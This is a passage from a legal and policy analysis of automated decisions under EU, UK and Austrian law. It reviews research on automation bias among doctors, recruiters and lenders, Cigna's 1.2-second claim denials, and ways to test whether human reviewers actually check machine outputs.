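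The bank's file could settle whether the score determined the refusal. The bank's lending rules would be the most useful document. If they set a minimum score and the applicant fell below it, the score determined the outcome whatever the letter said. The software's log would show whether the refusal followed the score within seconds or only after someone had opened the applicant's payslips. Notes in the file could show that an employee had calculated what the applicant could afford. The bank's figures on other applicants with similar scores would also help, as such figures did in *SCHUFA*, although they describe the bank's general practice rather than this refusal.

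The applicant can ask the bank for her data under Article 15, which may reveal the notes and the log but probably not the lending rules or the figures. The agency can ask its client for the file. Under the strict standard it had no reason to ask, since it won if the file stayed undisclosed. It now loses in that case, so agencies have an incentive to require clients to record why they refuse people. PayTechLaw had already advised banks to document how much weight they give the score relative to other criteria, and to be able to show a full assessment if they say the score plays only a supporting role.

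An employee's signature on the letter would not help the agency much. It shows that a person was involved on Wednesday, but the agency has to cast doubt on the role of the score it sent on Monday. To do that, it needs to show what the employee considered besides the score and that this could have changed the result.

The case would end differently if the agency had sent the bank only the unpaid bill and no score. The Bayreuth and Nuremberg courts agree that the agency would then have made no automated decision. If the bank fed the raw data into its own model, the applicant would have to bring any claim against the bank.

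### Section 37a

The German legislature has tried to make scoring lawful even when the score plays a determining role. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the old Section 31 of the data protection act could do this, so the government proposed a new Section 37a as an authorising law under Article 22(2)(b). The first attempt lapsed because the Bundestag's term ended before a vote. The coalition then added the section to a bill on consumer credit, and according to Hubrig it was to take effect on 20 November 2026.

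The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim but thought the February draft would not provide legal certainty. It objected especially to an absolute ban on using address data, which went further than Paragraph 31.

If Section 37a is compatible with EU law, a claimant who proves that the score played a determining role will no longer have shown that it was unlawful, because a statute will have permitted it. The proof will still matter for her right to an explanation, since the Federal Court of Justice held that this right does not depend on whether the decision was permitted. The agency will also owe her the safeguards that the Court of Justice requires of any authorising law, including human intervention. In 2025 the Bayreuth court found that SCHUFA had no procedure for human intervention when it calculated scores. People could have individual entries corrected or deleted,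 but nobody at SCHUFA reconsidered the score itself.

Permission to calculate scores would not necessarily allow a bank to refuse loans automatically. A bank that uses a minimum score may still need its own exception, or an employee who really considers the application.

### The Austrian employment service

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, VwGH) faced a similar question about a system used inside a single organisation. The public employment service (AMS) planned to use software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education and employment history. The software would sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the group would guide what support they received. An adviser would make the final decision and could depart from the software's result.

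The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year, partly because advisers made the final decisions. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment, so the lower court had to decide the case again. It held that Article 22 could apply even though an adviser made the final decision, because the calculation could itself count as the decision if it played a determining role in what the adviser did.

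The AMS ruling applies *SCHUFA* to a case with no third party. The Court of Justice had left it uncertain whether *SCHUFA* covered such cases. The employment service both ran the calculation and employed the advisers, so, unlike SCHUFA, it could not say that it had no idea how others used the result. A bank that scores its own applicants could also fall under Article 22 on this reasoning, even though an employee handles each file. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the Austrian court.

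The Austrian court has since used similar wording in cases about credit agencies. In June 2026 it described the condition as met when an automated result plays a determining role in a decision about the person, and mentioned a third party's decision only as an example (VwGH 2026). The court also treated as settled that the right to an explanation of the logic applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. That makes the Austrian data protection authority's more generous approach of 2020 hard to sustain.

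Proof should be easier to obtain in a case like the employment service's, because one organisation holds both the software's results and the advisers' decisions. It could compare them to count how often advisers moved someone to a different group. A jobseeker could not make that comparison from her own file, so a court or regulator would have to ask for it.

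## What people do when they review machine decisions

An adviser who can overrule the software, as at the Austrian employment service, may not notice when it is wrong. In recent experiments, reviewers often missed bad results even when they were qualified and had time to think.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer, deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many accept it. Two large experiments have also tested people who choose job candidates or borrowers.

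### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the average difference.

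*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms. They could see each whole image and an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

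The results for pathologists are more encouraging. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

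Rosbach and colleagues' 7% counts only pathologists who demonstrably knew better, while many of the radiologists might have struggled with those images anyway. The 7% figure is closer to automation bias as regulators understand it. It suggests that a system can improve decisions on average while still leading some reviewers to abandon correct ones, which harms the people affected by those decisions even if the average is better.

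Reviewers can make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which faulty computer prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had found unaided. A bank employee who opens only the files her software marks as doubtful risks an error of omission, because the software will not mark wrong refusals that it made with high confidence.

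### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

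About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the biased grades as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI, it became a preference for men. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

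The centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less definite about gender. Its results chapter says that both systems reduced a bias against men, and that among male professionals this clearly reversed into a bias against women. The effect on Italian applicants is the safer finding because it is the same in both accounts.

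These professionals did not rubber-stamp the AI's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias. A regulator who looked only at the override rate would have seen no problem. But the AI's bias still affected the results, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

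The professionals also saw only six characteristics for each applicant and could not ask questions or open a CV, so we can't tell from the experiment how well they would have done with a fuller file.

A US experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that when the AI favored one racial group, participants followed its recommendations up to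 90% of the time. The university describes the participants only as people, so "recruiters" in TechRepublic's headline may overstate their expertise.

The American participants followed the AI up to 90% of the time, and the European professionals followed it 55% of the time. Part of the gap exists because the 90% is a maximum and the 55% an average. The Americans also had a time limit, meant to match the minute or so that real screeners spend on a CV, and they were choosing between equally qualified people, so they had little else to go on. The European professionals knew what their system preferred and had often stated preferences of their own. Both groups still passed on some of the system's discrimination, which human review was supposed to prevent.

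### Why reviewers defer

One cause is the order in which reviewers see things. People give too much weight to the first figure they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers measure it by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and asking again. The weight a person gives the advice is then

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move towards it, divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave outside advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, while family doctors assessing cancer risk gave an AI about 0.54.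 In their own experiment, the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

Giving advice a weight of one half is sensible if the advice is independent and usually good, but harmful when the reviewer gives bad advice the same weight. The pathologists at least had their own first estimate to compare with the advice. The bank employee with the pile of refusals sees the model's result before she opens a file, so she never forms her own estimate.

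Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's result reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It also removes much of the time saving that made the software attractive, which may be why few of the employers and lenders described so far seem to work this way.

Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, the experts did not accept wrong advice more often, but they relied more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they did accept wrong advice.

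Volume matters partly because correcting a result takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. Participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra work, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Many office systems create the same imbalance by letting an employee approve a result with one click but requiring a written reason to change it, a rule that is easy to defend as good record-keeping.

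Fear of blame is harder to study, because an experiment cannot easily put someone's job at risk. In principle, an employee who follows the model and is wrong can blame the model, but if she overrides it and the borrower defaults, the mistake is hers alone. The JRC's follow-up interviews are consistent with this. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Only 13 volunteers took part, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

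Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work similar to their own, including all four that found no bias.

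The radiologists and the Pakistani physicians do not fit this view well, since they were experts working on realistic cases and still followed wrong advice. Experience seems to help, though. The very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Confidence is a poor guide to independent judgment, because pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

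### When people override a better system

A reviewer can also do harm by disagreeing. In the JRC experiment, most professionals would have earned more by following the AI. Banking professionals using the generic system chose applicants who repaid an average of 110 points on a loan of 100, while the applicants the system recommended repaid 120. In recruitment, the chosen applicants completed 60 sums and the recommended ones 65. Having the AI did not improve the professionals' choices, which were no better than random. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers did not set aside a separate group of applicants to test it on.

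In a study of 50 US physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnoses. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians spent around nine minutes on each case, so haste was probably not the main reason they failed to benefit.

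Discouraging overrides of the JRC's generic AI would have raised earnings but also increased discrimination, because that system was both more accurate and more biased than the fair AI. The fair AI's recommendations were worth slightly less (115 points in banking and 61 sums in recruitment). The professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences about applicants, so a high override rate does not prove that review is good either.

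Better information can help reviewers disagree with a machine when it is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Some physicians saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). The physicians still had to decide, but the other models' ratings guided their attention. If those models miss the same errors as the first one, wrong recommendations will get a green light.

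Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried warning people about bias. Their 48 participants, none of them experts, granted or refused parole to fictional candidates. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias when the AI's advice came with a chart of its possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. However, the researchers had balanced the advice in advance, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the balanced advice alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the advice. A real employer cannot assume that its software gives balanced advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that a different kind of explanation, of why an AI reached its result, can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself.

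### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In all these experiments, somebody at least looked at the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a report by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, in which apparently nobody did. The report relies on internal records from 2022 and interviews with former employees.

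In many US states, a doctor at the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told reporters that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy and to use medical expertise. Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's condition was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

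According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, roughly 3,000 per working day.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the records do not show what share of all claims were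 denied.

Cigna's reply does not explain the 1.2 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle". In his view, the list only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. That is an argument for automating the denials openly, much as the shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept. But the state rules required a doctor's review, and the denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

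In one of those letters, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that a patient's doctor had ordered because he suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no documented history of the deficiency, although he was unlikely to have one without a test. An independent reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so most patients would never reach a reviewer who read their file.

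Cigna's financial incentives resemble those of the bank with its pile of refusals. Former executives said that a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously paid such claims without looking at them. The company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A member of Congress also questioned the company in May 2023, ProPublica reported. In her letter, she cited another type of Cigna denial, of which about 80% were overturned, and suggested that PXDX might be leaving patients to pay for care their contracts covered.

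### Telling a careful reviewer from one who never looks

Cigna's records are unusually clear evidence of rubber-stamping because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. In most organisations the evidence is less clear, and the easiest figure to get is the override rate.

Suppose the bank's model drafts 1,000 refusals a month and the employee changes 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. If about 98% of the refusals are correct, a careful reviewer would change roughly that many, but so would an employee who reads nothing and overturns every fiftieth refusal because her manager expects some overrides.

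To tell them apart, the bank can mix 50 fictional files into the pile, each with a refusal it knows is wrong. In one, the model has treated a monthly salary as an annual one. In another, it has counted a debt that belongs to another person with the applicant's name.

| What the employee does | Ordinary refusals changed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each file, and the model is accurate | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 50 |
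| Releases every fiftieth applicant unread | 20 of 1,000 | 2 of 50 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | About 500 of 1,000 | About 25 of 50 |

An employee who catches 40 of the 50 planted errors is reviewing the decisions. Allowing for chance, the share she would catch in the long run is probably between 67% and 89%. Catching two errors is not evidence of review, because someone who releases 2% of applicants at random would catch one on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time.

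The bank must also check how many sound refusals an employee overturns, as the coin-tosser shows. An employee who distrusts the model enough will catch planted errors without reading a file, and one who approved everyone would catch all 50. The professionals in the JRC experiment followed the AI's strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, so they would have looked vigilant if the researchers had counted only how often they departed from its recommendations.

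Combined with the override rate, the result also gives an estimate of how many errors a reviewer missed. If the careful employee catches 80% of errors and her 20 overrides were all correct, the model probably made about 25 mistakes that month, and about five applicants were wrongly refused despite her review. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is often untrue.

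A planted error requires a known right answer, which is simple for a misread salary but much harder for a judgement about whether someone will repay. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about human oversight in general, since calling a reviewer biased presupposes knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Recruitment is especially difficult. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, lists the later job performance of hires as an outcome of an AI interview tool, but an employer never learns how well the rejected candidates would have done. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes expert testimony as the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. That seems too pessimistic about plain mistakes, which a bank can plant and count, but it may well be right about disputed judgements.

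Reviewers may also change their behaviour if they know about the test. Fifty extra errors in a month would more than triple the number the employee sees, which could make her more alert than usual. If the planted files were obviously odd, she would learn to recognise the test. The bank would do better to spread a few realistic planted files over the year. It must also make sure that none of them leads to a real letter or a real loan.

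Timing logs are easier to collect, since the software usually records them already. A very short time can show that nobody reviewed the case, as at Cigna, but a long time is weak evidence of a review because an employee can leave a file open while she answers the phone. Logs can also understate the time a good reviewer spends if she reads the files on paper and approves them together afterwards.

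Neither method shows that anyone considered a particular applicant, which is the kind of evidence Uber lacked. A test score from the spring can't prove how an employee handled a refusal in October, though it would still be useful evidence. A bank that can show its employee catches 80% of planted errors, and has her notes on the file, is in a much better position than one that can only produce her signature.

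### Should the law rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have chosen the wrong safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. By assuming that people can, the policies also make it acceptable to use algorithms that an agency should perhaps not use at all.

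The argument about legitimacy starts with officials' worry that an algorithm may be inaccurate or unfair. Requiring a person to check every result meets that objection without anyone fixing the algorithm. If the person cannot reliably catch its errors, the public has been reassured about a risk that still exists. A rule that restricts only fully automated decisions, such as Article 22, adds an incentive to involve people superficially. Green also warns that people who do step in may override the algorithm in harmful ways.

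He also argues that when something goes wrong, oversight rules shift the blame from the agency that chose the algorithm and the vendor that built it to the person who approved the result. Cigna is a private company, but its case fits this description. The company designed the process, decided what its doctors would see and sent them monthly figures on how quickly they had cleared cases, but the letters to patients had an individual doctor's name at the bottom.

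Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and, if it planned to rely on human reviewers, provide empirical evidence that the proposed kind of review works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had examined and approved this justification through a democratic process. The burden would fall on the agency before anyone is affected, whereas under the present rules it often falls on a driver or borrower afterwards.

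The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers, but less consistently than his argument needs. Trained pathologists did better with an AI than without one and rarely gave up a correct answer. Workload and the order of information also made a difference, and an organisation can change both. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that the people overseeing how Google polices Gmail accounts have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A company could solve that part of the problem if it was willing to pay for more staff.

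Defenders of individual review point to cases that no general test of a system would cover. In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable when a credit application is ambiguous. An algorithm may be accurate for 98% of applicants and still misread a protected address or an unusual payment. Institutional approval of the algorithm does not help the person affected, so someone has to be able to look at that file. But a reviewer with 1,000 refusals does not know which ones are ambiguous, so this argument supports giving people time on selected cases more than requiring a signature on every case.

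*Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the EU's AI Act, adds a reason for human involvement that does not depend on accuracy. It treats fairness partly as a matter of accountability and empathy. On that view, an applicant may have a claim to be heard by someone who can answer for the decision, even if that person makes about as many mistakes as the machine. This is a serious argument for human intervention after a refusal, when the applicant can speak to someone, but a much weaker one for review by someone who never meets or hears from her.

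*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, takes a position between Green and his critics. The article agrees that human oversight often fails. In the authors' own experiment, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the article also cites successes, including child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and concludes that the law should require organisations to test whether their oversight works. The JRC's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), similarly wants to move from individual reviewers to a wider system that monitors outcomes and shows decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

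Compulsory testing of human review would adopt the part of Green's proposal that is easiest to apply outside government. A private bank cannot put its lending model to a public vote, but it can plant 50 errors among the decisions an employee reviews and give a regulator the results. If the employee catches only two, the bank would have to improve the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

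## How other laws draw the line

How much an organisation gains from a rubber-stamp approval depends on how far the law relaxes its rules when a person is involved. Under Article 22 the gain can be large, because a bank without an exception may not let software alone refuse loans. Under some other laws the bank gains less by involving a person, and some laws apply whether or not a person took part. Both approaches give the bank less reason to have staff rubber-stamp decisions, but each leaves it other ways to avoid its duties.

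### The UK permits most automated decisions

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one that lacks "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

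Under the last few words of that definition, managers who configure a model do not count as involved in taking the decision, because they act before there is any decision about an applicant. Staff who hear complaints do not count either, because they come in afterwards. But the article does not define "meaningful", so a UK bank still needs the regulator's guidance to work out whether its employee had enough authority, time and information.

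Anyone applying the UK test must also consider how far the decision was based on profiling, though this factor alone is not decisive. It is most relevant to the employee who opens every file but nearly always follows the score. Her reading of the files helps the bank's case, but the weight she gives the score counts against it.

In *SCHUFA*, which does not bind UK courts, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right. Article 22A treats the employee's work and the profile's influence as parts of one question about a single decision. It does not define "decision", so it does not settle whether a credit agency's score can be one.

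### What a fake review saves

If an EU bank has no exception and its rubber stamp goes unnoticed, it escapes both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the safeguards that an exception would have required. UK law has mostly removed the first advantage. As Rijo explains, it permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve special category data such as health records.

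Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applications a month. A real review takes ten minutes, a signature takes five seconds, and reconsidering a refusal at the applicant's request takes half an hour. Assume that 5% of refused applicants ask for reconsideration, the same share that Cigna expected to appeal.

| What the bank does | Staff time a month | EU, with no exception | UK, no sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
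| An employee considers every application before refusal | 167 hours | Lawful | Lawful |
| Software refuses, and staff reconsider 50 cases on request | 25 hours | Prohibited | Lawful with the safeguards |
| An employee signs every refusal unread | 1.4 hours | Prohibited | Lawful only if the bank also provides the safeguards |

In the EU, the bank's only lawful choice is the full review, so faking it saves about 165 hours a month. In the UK, the bank can automate openly, which takes 25 hours a month, so faking a review saves only about 24. That smaller saving makes the risk of a fine or a lawsuit harder to justify.

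The result depends on how many refused applicants ask for a human review. If more than a third did, open automation would take more staff time than reviewing every application beforehand, and a fake review would save as much as it does in the EU. The UK rule gives banks an incentive to hide the right to human intervention in small print, because fewer requests keep their costs down.

A bank could also fake the reconsideration by having an employee confirm 50 refusals without reading the 50 requests. This is still better than rubber-stamping the original decisions, because the applicant knows that software refused her and can submit new information. If the bank ignores a payslip she sent, she has evidence that the review was nominal, whereas Uber's drivers never had such evidence.

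Companies still have some reasons to claim that a human made the decision. A company may not want to tell customers that software turned them down. The limits on automated decisions are also still tighter for sensitive data, so an insurer that uses health records gains more from a human sign-off than a lender that uses only payment histories. The change in incentives also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study mostly believed that their managers were making the decisions, so they would not have looked for an easier lawful alternative.

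### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before any of it becomes law.

The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, shows the governments' changes to the Commission's wording. The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

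The new wording keeps the same three exceptions, and a decision outside them would still be unlawful, although the opening sounds more permissive. It would also remove the old argument that a person must invoke the right before it applies. It would no longer describe the rule as a right belonging to the individual.

The change to the contract exception matters more. On the Working Party's narrow reading, a small lender would struggle to use this exception, because having an employee decide might achieve the same goal less intrusively. Under the Commission's proposal, the exception could apply even if the decision "could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

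"Necessary" would then apply to the decision rather than to its automation. A bank has to decide whether an applicant is likely to repay before it lends to her, so that decision is necessary for the loan contract. It would no longer matter that an employee could have made it. Under the accompanying recital, a controller choosing between equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The controller would therefore be comparing one piece of software with another, whereas the Working Party's test could also involve comparing software with a person.

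For lenders, this would bring EU law much closer to the UK's. The small lender could automate its refusals openly, inform applicants and offer human intervention to those who ask. It would then gain less from a fake review, just as in the table above. Employers and landlords could make a similar argument, since they too must choose between people before they sign a contract.

The change would be less useful to other organisations. A public employment service that sorts jobseekers into groups is not deciding whether to contract with them, so it would still need a law authorising the sorting or the jobseekers' consent. A credit agency could say that its score is necessary for the contract between the applicant and the bank, and the proposal would defeat the objection that a person could have assessed the applicant instead. But the agency would still have to show that the bank needed a score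 at all.

### What the governments changed

The governments rejected the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 early on. In March 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed a first compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). EDRi's separate commentary, *The Digital Omnibus*, also described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as no longer present.

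According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a 17 April note from the presidency chairing the talks, the second compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the article's basis in individual rights. But the presidency also endorses the Commission's point about necessity under the contract exception, which is that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make. Recital 38 of the June draft retains this point.

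| | Article 22 today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | A right not to be subject to the decision | A permission limited to three cases | A right not to be subject to the decision |
| Contract exception when a person could decide instead | Doubtful, on the Working Party's reading | Available | Available |
| Meaning of "solely" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

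The Commission and the governments agree on the change to the contract exception. In practice, that change matters more than the dispute over the form of the rule, because the exception determines whether an organisation considering a rubber stamp has a cheap lawful alternative.

The June draft keeps the separate limit on sensitive data and the safeguards, including human intervention, for decisions based on contract or consent. It keeps the word "solely" without defining it. The Working Party's test for token involvement and the *SCHUFA* ruling would remain relevant, and EU courts would still lack the statutory definition that UK courts now have.

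### Other changes that affect human review

Three smaller parts of the package would affect how people find out about nominal reviews.

The Commission proposed letting a company refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber's drivers wanted their data partly to contest the loss of their accounts. A company could have called that another purpose and withheld information that might reveal a rubber stamp. The June draft instead requires the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. That is better for claimants, although the recital's examples of abuse include a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company might well argue that this covers a driver who wants evidence to win a case, even though the driver is not trying to disrupt the case.

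Another change, described in the presidency's April note, would have barred national regulators from issuing guidelines on matters the European Data Protection Board had already addressed. The Board has endorsed the Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, so the change might have prevented regulators from publishing criteria as detailed as the Spanish and Dutch ones. By June the governments had softened it to a request, in a recital, that national regulators not contradict the Board. The Spanish criteria elaborate on the Working Party's test, so they should be compatible with that request.

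The package would also give some small organisations a reason to stay outside Article 22. Some small controllers with simple, direct relationships, such as a craftsman with clients or a sports club with members, would no longer have to give people the standard information about their data if those people probably had it already. A controller that makes solely automated decisions under Article 22 could not use this exemption. The incentive is slight, because the June draft also excludes complex processing, large amounts of data and employment, so a bank, for example, would not benefit.

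### Where the negotiations stand

None of these changes is in force. The June draft was due to go to the member states' ambassadors for approval, but it came off their agenda, and the matter passed to Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* described this as a sign of deadlock. The ambassadors discussed an Irish compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a position on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

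The October mandate came after the June draft, so its wording on Article 22 could differ, but there are some signs that it does not differ much. The autumn arguments were mainly about trade secrets and cookies, and the late change to the GDPR part that Rijo mentions requires the Commission to report on the burden on small companies. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the mandate's treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions no new change to automated decisions.

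Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. Rijo counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments there, and Rudl expects the position in February 2027. The Council had announced that Ireland would lead the talks, but Ireland's six-month presidency will have ended by then. The package will also miss the end-of-2026 deadline that the EU's heads of state and government set in March. A bank that wants to rely on the wider contract exception will have to wait until at least 2027, and Parliament may still reject the exception.

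### California's replacement test

California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" instead cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules on 24 July 2025, and California's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September. The duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo, who cites the law firm White & Case.

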